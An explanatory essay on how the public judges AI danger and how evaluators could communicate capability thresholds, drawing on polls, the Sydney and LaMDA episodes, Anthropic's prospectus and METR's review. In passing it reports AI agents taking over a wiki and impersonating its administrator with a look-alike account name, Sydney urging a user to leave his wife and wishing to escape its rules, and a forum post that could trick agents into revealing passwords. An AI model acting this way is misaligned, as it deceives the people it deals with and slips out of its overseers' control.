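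Open-ended questions come closer to showing how people judge AI danger, because respondents have to give their own reasons. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), two-thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe, and inaccurate output was among the main reasons they gave. These people treat poor performance as a danger, whereas someone who judges danger by creative skill would find weak puns reassuring. Their view fits the fairly high danger ratings that Myers and Everett's participants gave an unintelligent AI. But by "unsafe" they may mean only that a chatbot gives bad medical advice.

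When Pew asked a similar question in June 2025, about a quarter of people who thought AI posed high risks to society said it would weaken human skills and connections, the most common explanation. In Britain, YouGov had an AI interviewer ask people what they wanted AI companies to know. Participants raised worries about trust, control and misuse, and also praised AI's help with everyday work. They had chosen to chat with an AI, so they do not represent the country.

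The same person can have mixed reasons for worrying about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to trucks that drive themselves around the clock. He then brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill people, and said that people relate to it. His main concern was close to one about agentic capability, since the trucks would work for long periods without a human, but his idea of the danger also came partly from a film.

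Even a well-designed question about abilities could miss the source of people's fear. A pollster could describe a new AI model and ask what would worry people most to learn about it: that it is very funny, can pass for a person, can work alone for a week, or can break into a bank. Most people would probably choose the bank. But if attribute substitution is at work, people do not notice it, so someone whose fear came from a chatbot's wit could sincerely name hacking because it seems a more sensible reason.

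### Chatbots that seemed like people

Public reactions to real systems are another kind of evidence, since no researcher prompted them. In three well-known cases, humanlike talk first drew people's attention.

In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told *The Washington Post* that he believed the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. He had published conversations in which it wrote about its feelings and its fear of being switched off. Google rejected his conclusion and later fired him. Lemoine treated fluent talk about an inner life as a sign of a mind, so the episode is an example of the marker claim. However, he mainly wanted to protect LaMDA, including by having Google seek its consent before experimenting on it. This fits Gray and colleagues' survey, in which people were more reluctant to harm characters they saw as able to feel.

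Microsoft's Bing chatbot caused more fear in February 2023. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist for *The New York Times*, it called itself Sydney, told him it loved him, urged him to leave his wife and wrote about wanting to be free of its rules. Roose wrote that the exchange had unsettled him deeply, and Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations.

Sydney is probably the best public case for the claim that people judge AI danger by humanlike skill, because the chatbot alarmed people even though it could do little beyond searching the web and writing text. But people were reacting to its apparent hostility, jealousy and wish to escape, which are closer to evidence of bad motives than of skill. Two hours of equally fluent, charming conversation about gardening would have caused no alarm. Sydney's declarations were still a poor guide to what it would do, since a language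 model can produce such text by continuing a dramatic conversation.

Moltbook, a forum where AI agents posted and replied to one another while people watched, opened in January 2026. Some agents discussed whether they were conscious, and others set up a mock religion. Screenshots spread quickly, and some observers thought they showed machines organizing themselves. Others pointed out that people could tell their agents what to post, or pose as agents themselves. Security specialists worried for a different reason. Many of the agents had access to their owners' computers and accounts, so a malicious post could lead an agent to reveal a password even if no one on the forum was discussing consciousness.

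These cases became famous because they were alarming, so they cannot show how often humanlike talk alarms people. People have a huge number of pleasant and funny conversations with chatbots every day, and nobody reports them. Neuro-sama's viewers even pay for the entertainment.

### A hacking model and a resignation

Public attention turned to a model's capability in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used operating systems and web browsers. The company gave access only to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws first. Hardly anyone else could talk to the model, so public alarm could not have come from conversations with it. People had to rely on Anthropic's account and on journalists and security experts who explained it.

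The episode shows that a dangerous capability can become news even when the AI doesn't behave in a humanlike way. How far the news reached is less clear. A Balara (2026) report on a Fox News poll released that same month describes voters as worried mainly about privacy and jobs. By 63% to 13%, voters thought AI did more to hurt privacy than to help it, and by 56% to 21%, they thought it did more to hurt job creation in the United States than to help it.

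The alarm of September 2026 began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios, his warning drew 142 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, put the chance of AI destroying humanity within the next decade at more than 10%.

Politicians from both parties responded within about a day. Democratic senator Chris Murphy said the companies were in a race to build a "death machine", and Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Neither was reacting to a joke, a poem or a new test result. Axios points out that Anthropic's chief executive and others had given similar warnings for years, and attributes the greater impact this time to tone and timing. Washington was already nervous about the Hugging Face incident.

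This suggests that people can judge AI danger without relying on either folk markers or measured abilities. Those who cannot interpret a hacking test can still judge whether the person who ran it seems frightened. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job looks sincere, and almost anyone can judge sincerity, but giving up the job is weaker evidence that the researcher is right. View counts on X include people who were scornful or merely curious as well as those Coxon convinced.

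### Opinion before and after

The best way to measure an episode's effect is to compare answers to the same pollster's question before and after it. Few pollsters asked the same question at the right times, and Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI is rare. The table shows the closest pairs of polls.

| Episode | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, June 2022 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37%, November 2021 | 38%, December 2022 |
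| Sydney, February 2023 | The same | 38%, December 2022 | 52%, July–August 2023 |
| Moltbook and Mythos Preview, January and April 2026 | The same | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AI's effect on the United States will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42%, February–March 2026 | 39%, June–July 2026 |
| Insiders' warnings, September 2026 | AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
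| Insiders' warnings, September 2026 | AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll (2026)) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |

Opinion did not visibly change after LaMDA, although Pew changed its wording slightly between the two surveys. The only large change in the table is the 14-point rise around the time of Sydney. But Sydney was one of many events in those months, along with the first wave of mass chatbot use, the release of GPT-4, an open letter calling for a pause in AI training, and a statement by prominent researchers comparing AI with nuclear war.

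Annenberg's surveys give the best evidence on public reaction to Mythos Preview, because 1,241 people answered both times. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect fell by 2.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so a large rise in pessimism is unlikely. The surveys could detect a change of opinion, since they showed opposition to new data centers in people's own area rising from 49% to 61% over the same four months.

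For the September warnings, Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes the rise from 36% to 39% as a record since the question began in March. The September poll questioned 1,277 adults, with a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is:

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

A rise of 3 points is smaller than that, so it could be due to chance. Quinnipiac's figure fell by 2 points over a longer period, which the pollster describes as little change.

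These questions may miss fear of a future catastrophe, which is what Coxon and Hubinger warned about. Reuters/Ipsos asked about AI's present effect on society and Quinnipiac about daily life, so someone could come to fear extinction without changing either answer. The share of people who think AI is developing too fast would be more relevant, but the Pew and AP-NORC polls are too different to show whether it changed. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in October. But Pew let people answer "not sure", as 16% did, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, Pew's share was 75% (63/84).

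Opinion has shifted most clearly on the risk that AI will cause human extinction, and only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among American liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

### Skill, coverage and warnings arrive together

Suppose the rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was real. It could have three main causes, and the total change would be their sum:

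change in fear = effect of the models' skill + effect of press coverage + effect of expert warnings

The poll measured only the total change of three points, so it can't show how much each of the three causes contributed. The contributions could be 3 + 0 + 0, 1 + 1 + 1, or even −1 + 2 + 2 if using a helpful new model had calmed some people. A second or third episode would help only if the causes had occurred in different combinations. They usually occur together, because companies announce a capable model, journalists cover it, and experts respond in the coverage.

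Any of several events in September 2026 might have made people more worried about AI. OpenAI released Astra, with its Critical rating for hacking, early in the month. Coxon then resigned, and the story received heavy news coverage. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of people said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Most people also hear an expert's warning only through the press, so its effect is especially hard to separate from the effect of the coverage.

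Public fear of AI has not simply risen with its skill. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, before rising to 39% in 2026. Between 2023 and 2025, models became much more capable at both creative work and long tasks. Skill may still have had some effect on fear, but something else must have outweighed it during those two years.

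The models' skill alone also cannot easily explain the split between liberals and conservatives. Both groups had access to the same chatbots, with the same jokes and the same hacking ability, but only one group became more afraid. Politics is a likely reason, though liberals and conservatives may also use AI differently or read different coverage of it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found a similar pattern in confidence that AI will act in the public interest. Among Democrats it fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while among Republicans it rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence hardly changed, so the national figure alone would not have shown either shift.

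Surveys conflict on whether people who use AI are more worried about it than people who don't. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of non-users. The two surveys used different questions and reached different kinds of users. Users in early 2023 were early adopters who may have followed the debate about extinction, whereas by 2026 many people used AI at work. Neither survey isolates the effect of using AI, because people who dislike it may avoid it, and users' attitudes could have formed before they tried it.

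Pollsters could separate the causes by running an experiment inside a poll. They would randomly assign a third of respondents to read an insider's warning, a third a plain account of a hacking test, and a third a chatbot's funniest conversation. Everyone would then answer the same question about human survival. Because the assignment would be random, differences between the groups could not come from politics, past AI use or that week's headlines.

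## How evaluators could explain capability thresholds

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had reached its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and it disclosed this in a revision of the prospectus it had to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared this version with the two before it. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that it had made this mistake before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

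A lay reader could therefore learn that the decision was a forecast, but not which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when. They would also have needed to find the passage in a long financial document, since Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who looked further might have been more confused, because a day earlier Anthropic had said in a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think this model met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the safety document is about a single model and the forecast is about where the company's research is going.

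The word "met" could mislead people too. Restaurants meet hygiene standards by passing inspections, so "Anthropic has met a safety threshold" might sound like good news. It might also suggest that Anthropic must now stop, but the company's policy lists precautions it plans to take at this point, such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to check the logs for security threats. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

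Even people who study the policy have had trouble interpreting "doubling". After a rewrite in February 2026, readers pointed out that doubling the rate of progress could refer either to AI's abilities or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant abilities. In July it decided that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed without AI tools. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

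A sharp line can also make a small difference sound large. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97, only 1.5% short of doubling. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

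### The mental models method

An evaluator who has worked with a threshold for months may not notice what a newcomer would misunderstand. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023) explain in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* that people generally overestimate how well they understand one another, more so when their backgrounds differ more. They argue that experts cannot know what information people need without talking to them, or how well a message works without checking how people interpret it.

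Fischhoff had earlier helped develop a procedure for doing this. M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues set out the mental models method in *Risk Communication* (2001). A mental model here is a person's set of beliefs about how a risk arises and what can reduce it. The method's basic rule, in the chapter *Our Mental Models Approach*, is that a message should cover what people "need to know but do not already". It has five steps:

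1. Map what experts know. The researchers draw an influence diagram, with a box for each thing that affects the risk and arrows showing what affects what. The decisions that the audience faces determine what belongs in the diagram.
2. Interview laypeople. The questions are open-ended, so that people can bring up beliefs the experts never thought of.
3. Survey a larger group to find out how common each gap or mistaken belief is.
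4. Write a message about the gaps that matter most to people's decisions.
5. Test the message on members of the audience, then revise it and test again.

A few dozen interviews are usually enough for the second step. If 10% of people hold a belief and everyone who holds it mentions it, the chance of hearing it at least once in 30 interviews is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

But 30 interviews give only a rough idea of how common the belief is, so the survey is needed as well.

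One of the method's first subjects was radon, a radioactive gas that can seep into houses and cause lung cancer. In interviews, some people said that radon would contaminate a house permanently. They knew that nuclear waste stays dangerous for a long time and assumed the same of radon, which decays within days. A homeowner who makes this mistake may think nothing can be done and see no reason to test for the gas. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues wrote brochures based on the interviews and compared them with one from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Readers of all the brochures remembered simple facts about equally well, but readers of the new ones did better when they had to work out what to advise a neighbor with a high radon reading. A test of a message about AI should therefore ask people to use the information as well as recall it.

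AI is a harder subject than radon because experts disagree about much of the diagram. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that the science of whether humans could lose control of AI is young and has no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine that control. Mayer and Bruine de Bruin (2014), in *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications*, discuss how to adapt the method to emerging technologies. For AI, one sensible change would be to mark the arrows that experts dispute and tell readers what the marks mean.

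### The model that cannot joke

Under this method, evaluators who wanted to correct the belief that a model is harmless if it can't joke would start with a decision someone has to make. For example, a hospital manager must choose whether to install an urgent security update tonight, which would close the appointment system for two hours. She has heard that a new AI model can find flaws in this kind of software, but she has also tried the model and found its jokes weak.

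In the experts' diagram, the chance of a break-in would depend on how well the model can hack, who has access to it, how good its safeguards are, and whether the hospital has fixed its software. Humor would have no arrow pointing to the break-in. At most, a dotted line might connect humor to general ability, since the two may improve together.

Interviewers would then ask people like the manager what could make an AI dangerous to a hospital. They wouldn't mention jokes, because doing so could suggest the idea. If some interviewees brought up a model's silliness as a reason not to worry, a survey could measure how common this belief was.

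The belief that an unfunny model is harmless might turn out to be rare. Myers and Everett's participants gave even an unintelligent AI a danger rating above the middle of the scale, so weak jokes may reassure few people. A rough way to set priorities is to multiply the share of people who hold a mistaken belief by the share of them who would decide differently without it. If 5% of managers think an unfunny model is harmless, and correcting them would change one decision in five, that would change 1% of all decisions. If 60% don't know that criminals can use AI to find flaws in old software, and telling them would change one decision in ten, that would change 6%. With these invented numbers, evaluators should tell managers about the risk to old software and leave out the point about jokes.

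If the belief proved common, the message could read: "You can learn very little from a model's jokes about whether it can break into a computer. Testers check that separately." The evaluators would also need to make sure readers didn't conclude that unfunny models are especially dangerous. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, who apply the method to climate change, want messages to be truthful, brief, relevant and clear, and insist on testing them. Testing would let evaluators catch a misreading like this.

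### Numbered levels

Evaluators can report a threshold most briefly as a number. Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a 2024 announcement, the levels started at ASL-1, for very basic systems such as chess-playing bots, and rose through ASL-2 and ASL-3.

Biosafety levels describe a laboratory's precautions, but people could easily take "level 3" as a measure of how dangerous something is. Anthropic used "ASL" (AI Safety Level) for both models and safeguards until October 2024, when it restricted the term to safeguards. In 2025 it said that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It has since stopped using numbered lists of controls for future models because it found them too rigid, though it still uses the levels to describe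 its current safeguards.

A single rating can hide a serious danger, as hurricane categories show. The Saffir–Simpson scale rates hurricanes from 1 to 5 by wind speed alone, although water has caused most hurricane deaths in the United States. Hurricane Florence weakened from Category 4 to Category 1 before it reached North Carolina in 2018, where it then dropped more than 30 inches of rain in places. When Robert Meyer and colleagues surveyed residents by telephone as two hurricanes approached the US coast in 2012, the residents tended to think wind was the greatest threat, even where flooding was more dangerous. An overall AI danger level would have the same problem if a model was excellent at hacking but little help with weapons. OpenAI avoids this by rating each capability separately.

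The Torino scale, which astronomers use for asteroids that might hit Earth, combines the chance of a collision with the damage it would do. In early 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 out of 10, and its estimated chance of hitting Earth in 2032 rose to about 3% before falling almost to zero. A rise like this is a normal result of better measurement, though people following the news could mistake it for growing danger. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a region 100 times as wide as Earth, with Earth inside it. The chance of a collision is about 1%. If new observations shrink the region to 33 Earth-widths and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. One more observation may then show that Earth is outside the region, which would bring the chance down almost to zero.

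Evaluators should say what usually happens after a warning about AI abilities. Readers who know about asteroids might expect an AI forecast to fade as asteroid warnings do, which would be a mistake if the abilities it concerns have been growing for years. The astronomers' other solution was to change the label for levels 2 to 4 in 2005, from events "meriting concern" to events "meriting attention by astronomers", so everyone else can tell that they don't need to do anything yet.

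### Hours of human work

METR's time horizon is easier to picture than a capability level. The newsletter Understanding AI explains the trend to general readers by listing the length of task that successive models could complete, measured by the time a human programmer needs. GPT-3.5 managed tasks of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 of 4 minutes, o1 of 40 minutes, GPT-5 of 3 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 of 12 hours. Models also quickly reach the top of most tests, which then can no longer show progress. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* gives this as a reason to value METR's method, which allows scores from different tests to be compared on a single scale.

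When evaluators say a model "can complete tasks that take 12 hours," they mean it has a 50% success rate on them, but the phrase sounds as if the model reliably succeeds. They could instead write that they expect the model to finish about five out of ten tasks that would each take a programmer 12 hours. They would still have to describe the tasks, because hours of work don't measure danger.

### Demonstrations and consequences

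Evaluators could also show people a model doing something dangerous under controlled conditions. In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep from miles away while a journalist drove it on a highway. Fiat Chrysler soon recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A technical report on the same flaw might not have led to a recall, though one famous case can't show how often demonstrations work.

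A demonstration can mislead in either direction because it usually shows one attempt. Suppose a model breaks into a system on 2% of its tries. An audience that watches a single try will almost certainly see it fail and may feel reassured. But an attacker who can run it 100 times has a good chance of getting in at least once, assuming the tries are independent:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If evaluators show only a recording of a successful attempt, the audience may think the model always succeeds. Evaluators should say how many attempts they ran and how many succeeded.

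A consequence statement describes who could now do what, which levels and hours don't, and readers can understand it without knowing about tests. Anthropic's threshold for known kinds of biological weapons is already close to one, since it specifies people with an undergraduate science degree and what a model would help them do. But consequence statements can also prompt the wrong response. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) asked people how they would react to tornado warnings that described different amounts of damage. More people said they would act when the descriptions were more severe, but the most severe descriptions also led more people to say they would leave home, when sheltering indoors is often safer.

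Readers may also misinterpret words such as "significantly", "plausible" and "low". David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave people sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which used "very likely" for a chance above 90%. Readers typically took the phrase to mean much less, but printing the number beside it helped. METR's judgment that a catastrophic risk was "low" could be misread in the same way, because one person may think of 1 in 20 and another of 1 in a million. Evaluators who have no number to give could at least say what would have changed their verdict.

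Evaluators can probably explain most thresholds best by stating the consequence of crossing them and citing one test result in support. Readers can then see why the result matters and what evidence supports the claim.

### Whether messages change beliefs

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of present harms such as bias, or as beneficial. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. All groups worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

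The experiments answer a common objection to public warnings about advanced AI, which is that they make people less concerned about problems such as discrimination and fake news. But the participants read headlines, not test results. They also responded soon after reading, so the experiments cannot show whether their concern lasted.

Messages that claim more seem to have larger effects. Myers and Everett's text, which forecast machines far smarter than any human, had a much larger effect than Pauketat and colleagues' description of an autonomous assistant. News of Mythos Preview's real hacking ability had no clear effect on Annenberg's poll results, perhaps because few people heard about it or understood what it meant.

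None of these studies measured whether people understood a threshold better. A message could double people's concern and still leave them believing that the company had passed a safety test. Researchers could test understanding by showing each group the same result in a different format, such as a level, a number of hours, a recorded demonstration or a statement of consequences, then asking whether the company has stopped work and whether the model is already on sale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 60% to 70%, they would need about 350 people for each format.

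A chatbot might explain capability thresholds better than any fixed text because people could ask it about whatever confused them. But the methods that made Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate, so a company would have to check what its chatbot said about the company's thresholds.

### The dispute over humanlike language

News reports often say that AI agents that escape a test have "gone rogue". Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls this an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines but hides important issues. He describes agents from OpenAI that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on their tasks together. Some posed as the wiki's administrator, using an account name with one letter replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one.

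One advantage of humanlike language is that people understand it immediately. Most people know what it means for an employee to go rogue, but they may not know whether "unsanctioned agent behavior" means something serious or a minor problem such as a billing error. Human comparisons may also help people take sensible precautions. Anthropic's policy counts both staff and AI systems as "insiders" whose behavior the company plans to monitor. From that word, readers can see why a company would limit an AI system's access as it limits an employee's.

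On the other hand, "rogue" suggests resentment or a wish for freedom, and people who have learned to look for those may ignore a polite model that breaks into browsers. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney caused much alarm with its hostile manner, even though it could do little. Humanlike presentation may also make it harder for people to learn what an AI can do. A name and a typing effect seemed to have this effect in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, but the experiment was about mathematics, so its relevance to danger is uncertain.

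Much of the dispute goes away if evaluators compare a model's work with human work without giving the model a human personality. "It can do a job that takes a programmer 12 hours" compares the model with a person without implying anything about what it wants. "It made an account that looked like the administrator's" is as easy to follow as "it went rogue", and more useful to anyone who runs a website. Evaluators would then use words about motives only where tests of behavior support them. Some humanlike words are also accurate. The agents on the wiki did impersonate a person, and avoiding the word "impersonate" would make the description harder to understand.

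### Alarm, habituation and self-interest

Research on health warnings suggests that fear usually helps more than it hurts, so plain statements about danger may not cause the panic or despair that some people might expect. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined studies with 27,372 participants and found that frightening messages had an average effect of d = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behavior. The messages worked better when they told people they could do something about the danger. Most of the studies concerned actions an individual can take, such as getting a medical test, but a person can't do much about the pace of AI research. A threshold statement should therefore at least say what the company will do and, where possible, what the reader can do, such as installing updates.

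Repeated warnings may also lose their force. From 2002 to 2011, the US government used a five-color scale for the terrorism threat, and the national level never fell below the middle color, yellow. A warning that is always on gives people no reason to behave differently from one day to the next. False alarms can also do harm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

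Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first set, did not justify those safeguards. It replaced the threshold, which might have been triggered too early, with a checkpoint that calls for more testing. Companies could make the same distinction in public, with low-key notices for checkpoints and prominent warnings for thresholds that change what they do. They could also explain afterwards whether a warning proved correct. If the notices are too low-key, people may hear about a danger only after it has arrived. Anthropic's threshold allows for forecasts, which reduces this risk but makes false alarms more likely.

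Self-interest is harder to deal with because it can lead a company to either overstate or understate the danger. A claim that its models are speeding up its own research may attract investors, so a reader could suspect Anthropic of using a warning as advertising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had the opposite complaint about the original October prospectus. He thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Both suspicions are reasonable, and a reader cannot settle either from the company's wording.

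Companies also judge for themselves whether they have reached their thresholds. In a 2024 comment on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one reader complained that the company's safety measures now depended on its leaders' personal judgment rather than on tests specified in advance. Anthropic argues in the policy that fixed tests may miss new risks and that the most accurate tests change too often to be set beforehand. That is a fair point, but it means the public has to trust the company more. Cotra adds that companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could clearly verify or disprove.

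Outside review was only a partial remedy in this case. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. If so, publishing them could increase the risk that the threshold is about. A company in this position can still tell readers that it has withheld evidence, what kind it is, and who outside the company has seen it.

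Actions that require a sacrifice are also easier to believe than words. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay part of its next model's training by at least six weeks. Parekh describes these as voluntary steps toward laws that Amodei wants, so the threshold may not have caused them. But a general reader can understand a six-week delay, and outsiders may be able to check whether it happened.

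### One threshold statement, rewritten

The following is an illustration of how Anthropic's November statement might read for a general audience. Anthropic did not write it.

> **Illustration.** Anthropic has crossed one of its own warning lines. It expects its AI models to start improving about twice as fast as they would if AI were not helping much with the research. Dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, could then arrive before people are ready for them. This is a forecast, and Anthropic has not said when it expects the change or claimed that its current models have crossed the line. METR, an outside group that has seen some of the company's private data, thought the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but it could not publish most of its best evidence. Anthropic has not promised to stop its research, but it plans to record its most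 important AI development work, check the records for signs of trouble, and publish reports on what it finds.

The illustration says "crossed a warning line" instead of "met a threshold" so that readers don't mistake the news for a good test result. It gives the forecast its own sentence because the prospectus puts it in a subordinate clause. It doesn't mention jokes because no survey has shown that bad ones reassure enough people to justify it. It also leaves out many details a specialist would want, including the policy's other route to the threshold, in which AI could replace the company's whole research staff.

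Readers could still misunderstand some of the wording. "Twice as fast" may make people think of faster answers from a chatbot, and some may remember only the mention of weapons. Evaluators could give the text to 20 or 30 people and ask each to explain it to a friend who had missed the news. If several said that Anthropic had built a weapon, or that the chatbot on their phone had become dangerous overnight, evaluators would need to revise the second or third sentence before the text was published.
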